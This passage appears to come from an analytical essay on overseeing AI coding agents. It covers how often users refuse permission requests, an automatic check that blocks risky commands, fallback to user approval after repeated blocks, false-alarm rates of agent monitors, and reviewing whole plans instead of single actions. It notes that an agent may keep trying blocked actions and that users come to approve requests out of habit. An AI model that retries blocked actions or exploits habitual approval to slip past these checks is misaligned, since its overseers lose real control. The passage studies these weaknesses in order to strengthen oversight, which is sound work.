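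Anthropic used these results to justify replacing most requests with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The company has an interest in the comparison, and the testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose. The testers who reached 50 requests may also have clicked fastest from the start. Even so, a refusal rate of 13.6% is too low for human approval to be the main protection.

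The automatic check also counts the actions it blocks. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. This stops the agent from trying blocked actions indefinitely, but the user has to start deciding just when the session has become unusual, and may by then be approving requests out of habit.

False alarms make such habits reasonable. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agent sessions a day and 10 are harmful. At SafetyDrift's measured rates, the monitor would raise about 9 correct alarms and 117 false ones, so one alarm in 13 would be real. At DreamGuard's rates on the same data, about one alarm in five would be real, and at DreamGuard's rates on AgentDojo, one in 39.

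People may judge an agent's work better when they review more of it at once. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of single permission requests. This fits Huang's argument that people approve separate operations while the harm appears in the outcome, so a record could contain "forty-seven green lights" without showing what they led to. A better request would show the user the total, for example that the agent has already refunded $4,950 today and is asking to continue. The higher rejection rate does not prove that such requests would prevent more harm, since people may reject a plan only because they prefer another way of doing the work.
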